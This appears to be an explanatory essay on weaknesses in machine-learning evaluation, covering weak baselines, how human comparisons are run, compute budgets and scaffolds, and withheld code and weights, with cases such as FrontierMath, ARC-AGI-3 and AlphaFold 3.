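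Of the 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim judged those 76 by two rules:

- Compare the methods at equal accuracy or at equal running time.
- Compare with a numerical method that is efficient for the equation in question.

Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule. Two more were doubtful and 14 passed. The papers that passed tended to report smaller gains.

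The second rule requires judgement, since even specialists find it hard to predict which standard method will be fastest on a given problem. McGreivy and Hakim counted a paper as passing when they were unsure. They also emailed each paper's authors and got 15 replies covering 23 papers. In six replies, the authors disagreed with the verdicts, and the replies as a whole led McGreivy and Hakim to change six entries. Someone else might judge a few papers differently, but many verdicts would have to change before the 79% became a minority.

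They then reran ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited papers, with stronger baselines. The standard method did better in seven of the ten. The most cited paper, on a technique called the Fourier neural operator, had claimed a speed-up of "up to three orders of magnitude", reporting 0.005 seconds for the network and 2.2 seconds for a more accurate standard solver. The network was seven times faster than a standard solver of comparable accuracy, and it ran on a GPU while the solver ran on a laptop's ordinary processor. That may still be a useful gain, so a weak baseline doesn't prove that a method is worthless.

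Another well-known paper followed the equal-accuracy rule but used a weak baseline. It reported that a learned solver was 40 to 80 times faster than an equally accurate standard one. But for that kind of flow, a different standard method, called pseudo-spectral, runs more than 80 times faster on a GPU than the paper's baseline. The same researchers later tried a pseudo-spectral baseline and found that it beat a similar learned solver.

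Readers also hear less about unfavorable comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim examined 60 papers on physics-informed networks, whose authors must have known that their method was slower than the standard one. Only five mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform the standard method.

The time per run also leaves out the time spent building the solver. McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting how many runs it takes to make up for that. Suppose the learned solver in the invented example took 0.025 seconds, so that it really was twice as fast as the coarse grid, and its training data had required 1,000 fine-grid runs. Those runs take 100,000 seconds, and each use of the solver saves 0.025 seconds. It would take four million uses to save as much time as the training data required, even if training the network took no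 time.

### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

Biologists can turn a gene up or down in living cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Testing every gene this way is expensive, and testing every pair is not feasible, so several groups have built models to predict the results. Some of these are *foundation models*, which are first trained on a large and varied dataset, in this case gene activity in millions of individual cells.

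Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep learning models (GEARS and CPA). The researchers adapted scBERT, Geneformer and UCE, which were not designed to predict the effects of gene perturbations.

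The first test used an existing experiment on cancer cells, which had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes in pairs. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the results for the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits. One baseline always predicted no change. The other added the effects of the two single genes, without using any data on pairs. If a third gene normally has an activity of 5.0, which rises to 6.0 when gene A is turned up and to 5.5 when gene B is, the additive baseline predicts 6.5 for the pair.

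All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline across the 1,000 most active genes. The additive baseline can't predict surprises, where the effect of a pair differs from the sum of the individual effects, so a sophisticated model ought to help there. The researchers found 5,035 surprises among 124,000 possible ones, and none of the models identified them better than the baseline that predicts no change.

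In the second test, which used three other datasets, the models had to predict the effects of altering single genes that were not altered in their training data. The baselines were a simple linear model and the average over all the alterations in the training data. None of the deep learning models consistently beat either baseline. A linear model given results from the same kind of experiment in another type of cell beat everything else.

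The original papers had reported better results, apparently in part because their baselines were weak. Some compared their models with CPA, which was not designed to handle unseen genes. The linear model in scGPT's comparison appears to have predicted no change for any gene it had not seen.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took some care to avoid the opposite problem of running the deep learning models badly. They asked the models' developers to review the code for the comparison. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the published figures come from the original code. The main limitation is that the study used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. Geneformer's developers had deliberately excluded such cells from its training data.

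### The replies about measurement

Several groups replied that the measures were at fault. According to *Needles in the Haystack*, a 2026 conference paper, only a tiny fraction of genes change meaningfully in these experiments, so predicting the average gives the right answer for most genes but the wrong one for those that matter. Mejia and colleagues had argued in *Diversity by Design* (2025) that models can score well on common measures by predicting averages.

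Suppose an experiment covers 1,000 genes and changes 20 of them by one unit each (these numbers are also invented). A prediction of no change has squared errors that add up to 20. A second model predicts the 20 changes but is off by 0.2 on every gene, so its squared errors add up to 1,000 × 0.04 = 40. The prediction of no change is useless, yet it has half the total error. If we count only the 20 genes that changed, the second model's total is 0.8, compared with 20 for the prediction of no change.

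Miller and colleagues (2025) gave the fullest version of this reply in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They used 14 datasets to check how well each of 13 measures distinguished a prediction known to be good from one known to be uninformative. Several common measures often did this poorly. On the measures that did it well, deep learning models beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive one.

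This reply is good, but it doesn't refute the 2025 result. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also scored the predictions for pairs on only the genes that changed most, and reached the same overall conclusion. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) pointed out in a talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, that such measures have their own weakness because they leave out the genes that stayed the same. In the invented experiment, a model that predicted a one-unit change in all 1,000 genes would get a perfect score on the 20 that changed.

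In *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison so far, covering 13 models, 25 datasets and 24 measures. When they compared predicted with actual gene activity, most datasets gave correlations above 0.95, and small effects looked easiest to predict because cells that have barely changed resemble untreated cells. Large effects scored better when they compared the predicted *changes* in activity instead. PerturbNet was best at recovering which genes had changed, both for unseen genes and for pairs. No model consistently generalized to new cell types.

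Simple baselines were still winning some comparisons in November 2026. *OCCAM* (2026) introduced a new model that came first in 8 of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but in only 5 once simple baselines were included. On one type of cell, it and the other trained models had at least ten times the error of a baseline that predicts the average untreated cell. *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports that, on measures chosen to pick out the effect of each alteration, a simple linear baseline beat all the deep learning models tested.

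A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out", which seems right about whether these models are useful at all. Some of them are probably better than simple baselines at picking out the genes that respond most. But no one has shown a model that beats them across measures and cell types, as a general model of the cell should. Julio Saez-Rodriguez of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, interviewed in Allueva y Álava's *Benchmarking* (2026), advises choosing the measure according to what the predictions are for. A laboratory looking for 20 genes to test next should care much more about how well a model ranks genes than about its average error.

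### When the baseline is a person

Labs often compare their models with people, and the meaning of a claim of "expert level" performance depends on who those people were and what they were allowed to do. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 101 papers that introduced tests in which models answer questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of participants. Only one of the 101 mentioned a time limit for the people tested.

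In one study, people and 20 AI models answered the same 960 questions about images. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and got the question afterwards, they were right 67% of the time, and 13 of the models beat them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they were right 81% of the time, and only six models beat them. So a lab could truthfully call seven of these models better or worse than humans, depending on how it ran the human test.

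People can score higher than even the 81%. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, people scored 61% under the more generous conditions, while the test's makers had reported a human score of 99%. The comparison is rough, because Kang and colleagues used a sample of the questions and reduced each to two options. They suggest that some details may have been too small to see on a screen of fixed size. If people can't zoom in, their score is a weak baseline for a model that receives the full image.

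*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is guidance for labs on reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. Under this guidance, a lab that compares a model with people should report who they were, how it recruited and scored them, how it got their best performance, and how their test differed from the model's. A lab that used no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. The guidance covers only reporting, so a lab with a weak baseline could comply by disclosing these details.

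Human baselines vary widely even when the details are public. The table draws on three 2026 papers: *VISTA*, which is about AI systems that play games; *AppSci-Bench*, which tests whether AI can build AI agents for business tasks; and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn), which tests how well a model chooses and interprets machine learning experiments.

| Test | People | Conditions | Human figure used |
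|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 486 members of the public, ten per game | No instructions, 30 minutes per game at most | Upper-median number of actions among those who finished the level |
| GameWorld (games) | Two computer science graduate students | 100 actions per task | In *VISTA*, the novice's score |
| AppSci-Bench | Two per task | About four hours, AI coding assistant allowed | Both attempts |
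| TasteVal | 24 experts, at least two per task | 40 GPU-hours, no AI help with choosing or interpreting experiments | Best attempt on each task |

ARC-AGI-3 leaves out people who failed a level, so its human baseline is better than a typical player. On AppSci-Bench, the people could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, so it compares an AI system with people working with AI. The AI system did worse than the stronger of the two people on most tasks, but that is little evidence of how it would do against people working alone.

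Pay matters as well, since someone on a flat fee earns no more by trying harder. Kang and colleagues excluded one online participant for clicking through the questions. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of their experts to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the field and writing a short review before they started.

TasteVal is one of the more careful human comparisons. Its experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Experts and models had the same budgets, and both passed their ideas to the same AI model, which wrote the code, so programming skill didn't affect the result. TasteVal compared the best expert attempt with the average of six runs of each model, which favours the humans. The experts still needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score.

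The 95% interval around that figure runs from 1.15 to 4.37, and it may be too narrow. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it by resampling the tasks and the runs, but each task has only one expert baseline, so the interval doesn't allow for the chance that other experts would have found a quicker route. Jaffe and Sherburn also keep the tasks secret to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't judge whether each expert was well matched to the task.

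### A control group as the baseline

Some safety evaluations measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. The natural baseline for these is a *control group* of similar people who don't have the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* to test whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus.

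The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 77 could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants then worked without guidance in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, for hourly pay and a completion bonus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

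The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant difference, but the interval is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

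The cell-growing task shows why the control group matters. In that task, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Without the control group, the 69% success rate would look like alarming evidence that AI can turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

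Some results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but the steps are not independent, because someone who fails early also misses the later ones. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues turned to that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

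The trial was too small for the completion rates it ended up with. Its planners had expected about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the actual rates, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling.

The results also apply to a particular set of models. Participants began in June 2025 with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI models including o3 and GPT-4.5. They got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The researchers used versions without safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, so classifiers did not cause the weak results. But many participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case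 estimate, and labs have since released much stronger models.

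## How much computing and effort went into the score

Google's researchers objected that outsiders had tested AlphaChip with too little computing. A lab can make the same objection whenever an outsider runs its model and gets a lower score. A trained model's score on a test can change with longer reasoning, more attempts, a vote among several of its answers or better tools. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. The *budget* is the computing they allow, usually counted in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

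### Sixteen attempts at one problem

Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem each time it tries. It fails once with probability 0.9 and fails k independent attempts with probability 0.9^k. In general, a model with success rate p has this chance of at least one success in k attempts:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. A lab that counts any success in 16 attempts can therefore report 81%, even though a customer who asks once has only a 10% chance of getting a correct solution.

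The formula applies to one problem at a time. If a model always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, its average is also 10%, but its score stays at 10% after 16 attempts. Real tests fall somewhere in between. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and reported in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that the share of problems solved at least once levelled off below 50%. An outsider therefore can't calculate from a published average what the score would have been with more attempts.

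When any success among the 16 answers counts, the grader uses the answer key to find the correct one. Someone who asks a tax question 16 times and gets several different answers has no answer key to show which one is correct.

Voting lets the model choose an answer unaided, but it only works if the right answer is the most common one. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers vary widely, a vote among 64 answers will nearly always pick the right one. The vote will nearly always pick a wrong answer if the model is right only 10% of the time and usually makes the same mistake.

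In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much an outside check on answers raises a model's score. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, they let six models submit as many answers as they liked within the budget. When models received feedback on whether each answer was right, resubmitting raised scores 25 points above those for first answers. When they received only confirmation that the answer had been saved, the gain was 9 points, even though any correct submission still counted. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

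Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is reasonable when successes are easy to identify. A programmer can run 16 versions of a program against a set of tests, and a hacker can see which of 16 break-in attempts worked. This way of scoring is a poor guide to medical advice, because the patient can't tell which answer is right.

Many users need a model to be right every time. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, it will get it right k times in a row with probability p^k, so a 97% chance on one try becomes 89% over four. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models at Google DeepMind on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four similar ones. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but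 their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and a whole family.

The researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Because the exam concentrates on known weak spots, its results don't mean that the best models get one in seven easy questions wrong in general.

### How much of a score is luck

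The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those its makers could have asked, and a model may do well or badly on that sample by chance. The *standard error* measures how much chance typically shifts the score. For n questions and a true success rate of p, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. If a model can answer half of all such questions, its score on 100 of them has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and will usually fall between 40% and 60%.

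Halving a score's margin of error takes four times as many questions. Running the same 100 questions again averages out the model's inconsistency, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from which questions the test's makers happened to choose.

The hardest benchmarks tend to be small because experts have to write every problem. Epoch AI tests models on 48 problems in the original Tier 4, the most difficult part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Larger gaps can also be due to chance. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. If the model had learned the answers in training, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI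 could see, but Epoch AI doesn't consider the difference statistically significant.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rival models scored around 2%. On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% for the released model, as TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI’s o3*. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark had already caused what Fortune (2025) called "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions for all but 50.

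The two results differed in several ways.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said at the announcement that o3 got its score in "aggressive test-time compute settings". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* adds that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's. So OpenAI had disclosed that the score depended on the amount of computing used, although the headlines featured the higher figure.

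**Scaffold.** Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold of its own. This is plausible, but Epoch AI was guessing.

OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. If the later set contains the earlier one, this can't be the main explanation for the gap. A 10% score on the later set is 29 problems, and even if all 29 were in the earlier set, o3 would have scored only 16% on it. Luck can't explain the gap either, since the standard errors are about 3 points for OpenAI's figure and 2 for Epoch AI's.

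**Model version.** OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said that the company had optimised the released model for cost, speed and everyday usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The best support for this explanation comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks and tested the December preview of o3 and later the released model. It found that the released model did significantly worse, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. The foundation also said that every released version had a smaller computing allowance than the preview.

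The smaller budget and the changed model probably account for most of the gap. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed without the December model and its settings. The gap is weak evidence that OpenAI made up its figure, but the 25% came from a system that customers couldn't use.

FrontierMath scores have since risen so far that the dispute is no evidence of what AI can do in mathematics today. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revised version released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Old and new scores are therefore not comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a score of 98% on the revised Tier 4, effectively the maximum.

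### One model in two scaffolds

On CORE-Bench, which tests the ability to reproduce published papers, outsiders could change the scaffold and keep the model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark makers' scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, and the higher-scoring run also cost less. The benchmark's leaderboard lists the run in the makers' scaffold at $169 on its page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and the Claude Code run at $87 on its page for *Claude Code*.

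*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* suggests two possible reasons why the scaffold mattered so much, though the benchmark's makers were unsure. Anthropic's newer models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or the detailed instructions in the makers' own scaffold may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. If the first explanation is right, a standard scaffold isn't neutral, because only the lab can train its model to suit its own software.

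Some of the grading errors that the makers later corrected came from a reasonable rule that failed in an unexpected case. The makers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had zero width, so even a tiny rounding difference counted as a mistake.

CORE-Bench is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project that runs many models through the same software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. Before these runs, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same scaffold (the software around the model), so most published comparisons did not separate the model's effect on the score from the scaffold's.

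In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave the same or lower accuracy. On a web-browsing test, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another cost $171, but their scores differed by two points. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a programming test.

A more recent case involved much more money. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results on the test of unfamiliar games using two scaffolds. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations.

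| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

OpenAI's announcement gave 99.9%, which is accurate for high effort with the provider adapter. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that a draft sent to journalists had given 98.6%, ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. OpenAI said that adjustments between draft and final version are normal. The two figures appear to come from the same model at different settings. Choosing the best of several settings is a mild form of counting the best of several attempts, though it makes little difference here.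 The choice of scaffold matters far more, changing the score by 36 points at maximum effort. Which scaffold is fairer depends on the question, since a customer who can use the adapter gets the better performance, while a comparison between companies needs conditions that all their models can share.

### What a larger budget buys

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They used one simple scaffold, gave each model five attempts per task under each feedback rule, and recorded how the score changed as the number of tokens grew. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the budget testers typically use.

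| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. The gains in the two software rows are small because testers already allow millions of tokens there, and most of the benefit comes at smaller budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on those two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, stopped rising within the small budget that testers already use.

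These results don't necessarily contradict the Princeton finding that more reasoning often doesn't help, because the two groups varied different things. The Princeton group changed how much a model reasons at each step, and its "high" setting for Anthropic's models was only 4,096 tokens. AISI changed how long a model could keep working on the task. If a model can run its code, it can use another million tokens to find errors and try again.

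The score also depends on how the tokens are divided. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the largest budget into ten short attempts, and counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose by less than 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

Scores on hacking tests depend heavily on how many tokens a model can use. AISI measures a model's *time horizon* on these tests, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when a model had at least 10 million tokens. AISI found that success rates rose by about the same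 number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many additional tokens as the last.

### When a low score is the reassuring one

A lab advertising a model wants a high score, so outsiders worry that it used an unrealistically large budget. When a lab argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it benefits from a low score, and outsiders should worry that it didn't try hard enough. A short time limit, clumsy tools and a single attempt will all make a model look safer. A lab may test this way without being dishonest, since a small budget is also cheaper and more convenient.

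AISI's simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, shows how much computing can affect a score. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A lab that stopped every run at 10 million tokens could have truthfully reported that its model never succeeded.

Testing every new model at the same small token budget tends to underestimate both the latest model's capabilities and the speed of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI estimates that the growth in hacking time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

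Not every safety evaluation needs an enormous budget. McFadyen and colleagues point out that low-budget results are also useful, because they show what a poorly funded attacker could do. But prices fall quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of o3 had dropped by 80% since its release, so a criminal group may soon be able to afford an attack that only a government can afford this year. It therefore makes sense to test a claim that a model is safe with a budget well above what a typical attacker would spend today.

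A model's score depends on the testers' skill and tools as well as the number of tokens used. McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound because they used a simple general scaffold, and a specialist might get more from the same model. That caution applies even more to labs' low scores on dangerous tasks. Readers can't judge such a score without knowing what the testers tried and whether the score was still rising when they stopped.

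### Who can afford to repeat the test?

A university group can afford to run many tests. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of about $800 for running one system on eight benchmarks from the Princeton leaderboard. The strongest models can cost much more, up to $2,829 for a single run on GAIA, a test of web research. The Princeton group skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on its web-browsing benchmark because it expected to pay about $20,000.

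These costs leave gaps in the public record. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 runs from the leaderboard, covering 54 models, only nine of which appear on every benchmark. Because so many combinations of model and benchmark are missing, outsiders can often check whether a lab's score is roughly plausible but can't repeat the evaluation with the lab's budget.

A fixed, published budget makes the comparison fairer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved mathematics problems and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other systems solved none. This design addresses the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that, with AI results in mathematics, "successes are announced and failures are not" and labs frequently don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost. A full set of attempts could still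 cost $20,400 per system, and we can't infer from a score of zero at $300 per problem how a system would do with $3,000.

McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report a curve of score against computing instead of one number. If OpenAI had published such a curve for o3 in December 2024, Epoch AI could have compared its own result with OpenAI's score at the same computing budget. A result well below the curve would have suggested that the two tests differed in the model, the scaffold or the questions.

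A curve wouldn't settle every dispute, though, because it applies only to a particular scaffold and model version. Astra's two scaffolds would give very different curves. Cost is also an awkward scale, because a price change can shift a whole curve. In the standard scaffold, Astra's runs even became cheaper as its reasoning effort rose, because it finished the games in fewer moves. Token counts are steadier, but a token from one model doesn't cost the same as a token from another. Curves are also expensive to produce, as the eight Astra runs in the table cost about $226,000 in total.

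Outsiders, such as a university group, could contribute most by rerunning the low-budget points on a lab's curve and checking whether the results match. If they do, the lab probably described its set-up accurately. A match is weaker evidence about the high-budget scores, since some curves flatten and others keep climbing. AISI is working on ways to forecast those scores from cheaper runs, but for now someone has to pay for the long runs to find out.

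## Code, data and models that outsiders cannot get

Epoch AI could not have repeated OpenAI's December 2024 test of o3 on any budget, because customers never got the version OpenAI had tested. Outsiders often lack something they need to check a result, such as a program's code or a test's questions. How much that matters depends on what is missing and whether they can find or build a substitute.

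### What each missing piece prevents

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights, a suitable program and enough computing power can run the model on their own machines. *Logs* record what the model did during a test, step by step.

| Missing | What outsiders can't do | What they may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Rerun the original method, or find steps that the paper left out | Write their own version from the description |
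| Training data | Repeat the training, or search the data for test questions | Test the finished model on new cases |
| Test questions | Repeat the test, or judge whether the questions suit the claim | Test the model on other questions |
| Weights | Run the model without the company's permission, or keep a copy | Send the model questions through the company's service |
| Logs | See how the grader treated each answer, or whether a tool broke | Run the test again and keep their own logs |

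The substitutes in the last column are often poor for safety claims. Suppose a lab reports that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, labs making such claims typically withhold the prompts and the instructions for rating the answers. An outsider could write new prompts and find that the model refuses only 80% of them, but the lab's prompts may have been easier to recognise as harmful. A claim that extra training cut toxic answers by 80% is even harder to check, because checking it requires the *reward model*, the program that scored answers during training, and labs almost never release that.

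### AlphaFold 3

In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs on AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the DNA, RNA and small molecules that attach to them. The paper came without the program's code, although anyone could download the code of its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, and biologists had built many other tools from it. Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only on a website, which allowed ten predictions a day and accepted a limited range of small molecules.

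Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They wrote that one of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. They also complained that the limit of ten predictions a day ruled out large tests. At that rate, trying the program once on each of 1,000 structures would take 100 days. The website would not accept new molecules of the kind that drug developers design, so nobody outside the two companies could test the paper's claim that the program could handle them.

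*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal considers several factors, including biosecurity, when it allows authors to withhold code, and works with them on alternatives. Here the alternative was *pseudocode*, a step-by-step description of a program that people can read but a computer can't run. Wankowicz and colleagues replied that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months.

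The biosecurity argument fits badly with DeepMind's own explanation. The company had said the website balanced access for researchers with its commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. An opinion piece in Undark pointed out that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as a reason for limiting access.

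After more than 500 people signed the letter, the AlphaFold 3 team announced that it would release the model for academic use. It released the code on 11 November 2024, for non-commercial use only. In *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, Goddard (2024) told users of a molecular graphics program that academics could apply for the weights and expect an answer in two or three days. Drug Discovery Online (2025) reported that a year later the training code was still missing and only academics and nonprofits had access to the model. They could now test the model's predictions on as many structures as they liked, but they couldn't repeat its training.

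### How close the copies came

Other groups built their own programs from the published description of AlphaFold 3 without waiting for the release. Chai Discovery, a start-up, published Chai-1 in September 2024, and researchers at MIT followed with Boltz-1 in November. Unlike outsiders in the chip placement dispute, they could get most of the data they needed, the protein structures that laboratories have measured, from a public archive.

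*Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* reports that Boltz-1 did about as well as AlphaFold 3. The differences in predicting how proteins bind to each other and to small molecules were small enough to be due to chance. AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate overall, which Boltz-1's developers think is probably because extra training data helped it with DNA and RNA.

In a separate check of whether predicted structures were physically possible, about 58% of AlphaFold 3's structures passed, compared with 43% of Boltz-1's and 27% of Chai-1's. Boltz-1x, a modified version of Boltz-1, passed 97% of the time. So outsiders who had rebuilt AlphaFold 3 could also fix a weakness that their version shared with it.

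Independent tests have been less favourable to the copies, at least for molecules the immune system uses to recognise its targets. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* compared the three programs on two types of these molecules, antibodies and T-cell receptors. The researchers generated 100 structures per case with each program, and AlphaFold 3 generally did best on all three kinds of binding tested. It also came well ahead of the others in the FoldBench benchmark, correctly predicting how antibodies bind to their targets in 47.9% of cases, according to *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*.

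Published accounts disagree about the next version, Boltz-2. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* credits it with a notable improvement over AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, while *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* describes its predictions as slightly less accurate. In February 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released Protenix-v1. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports ByteDance's claim that Protenix-v1 beats AlphaFold 3 with the same training-data cutoff date, model size and computing per prediction. Those conditions make the comparison fair, but the claim comes from the developer.

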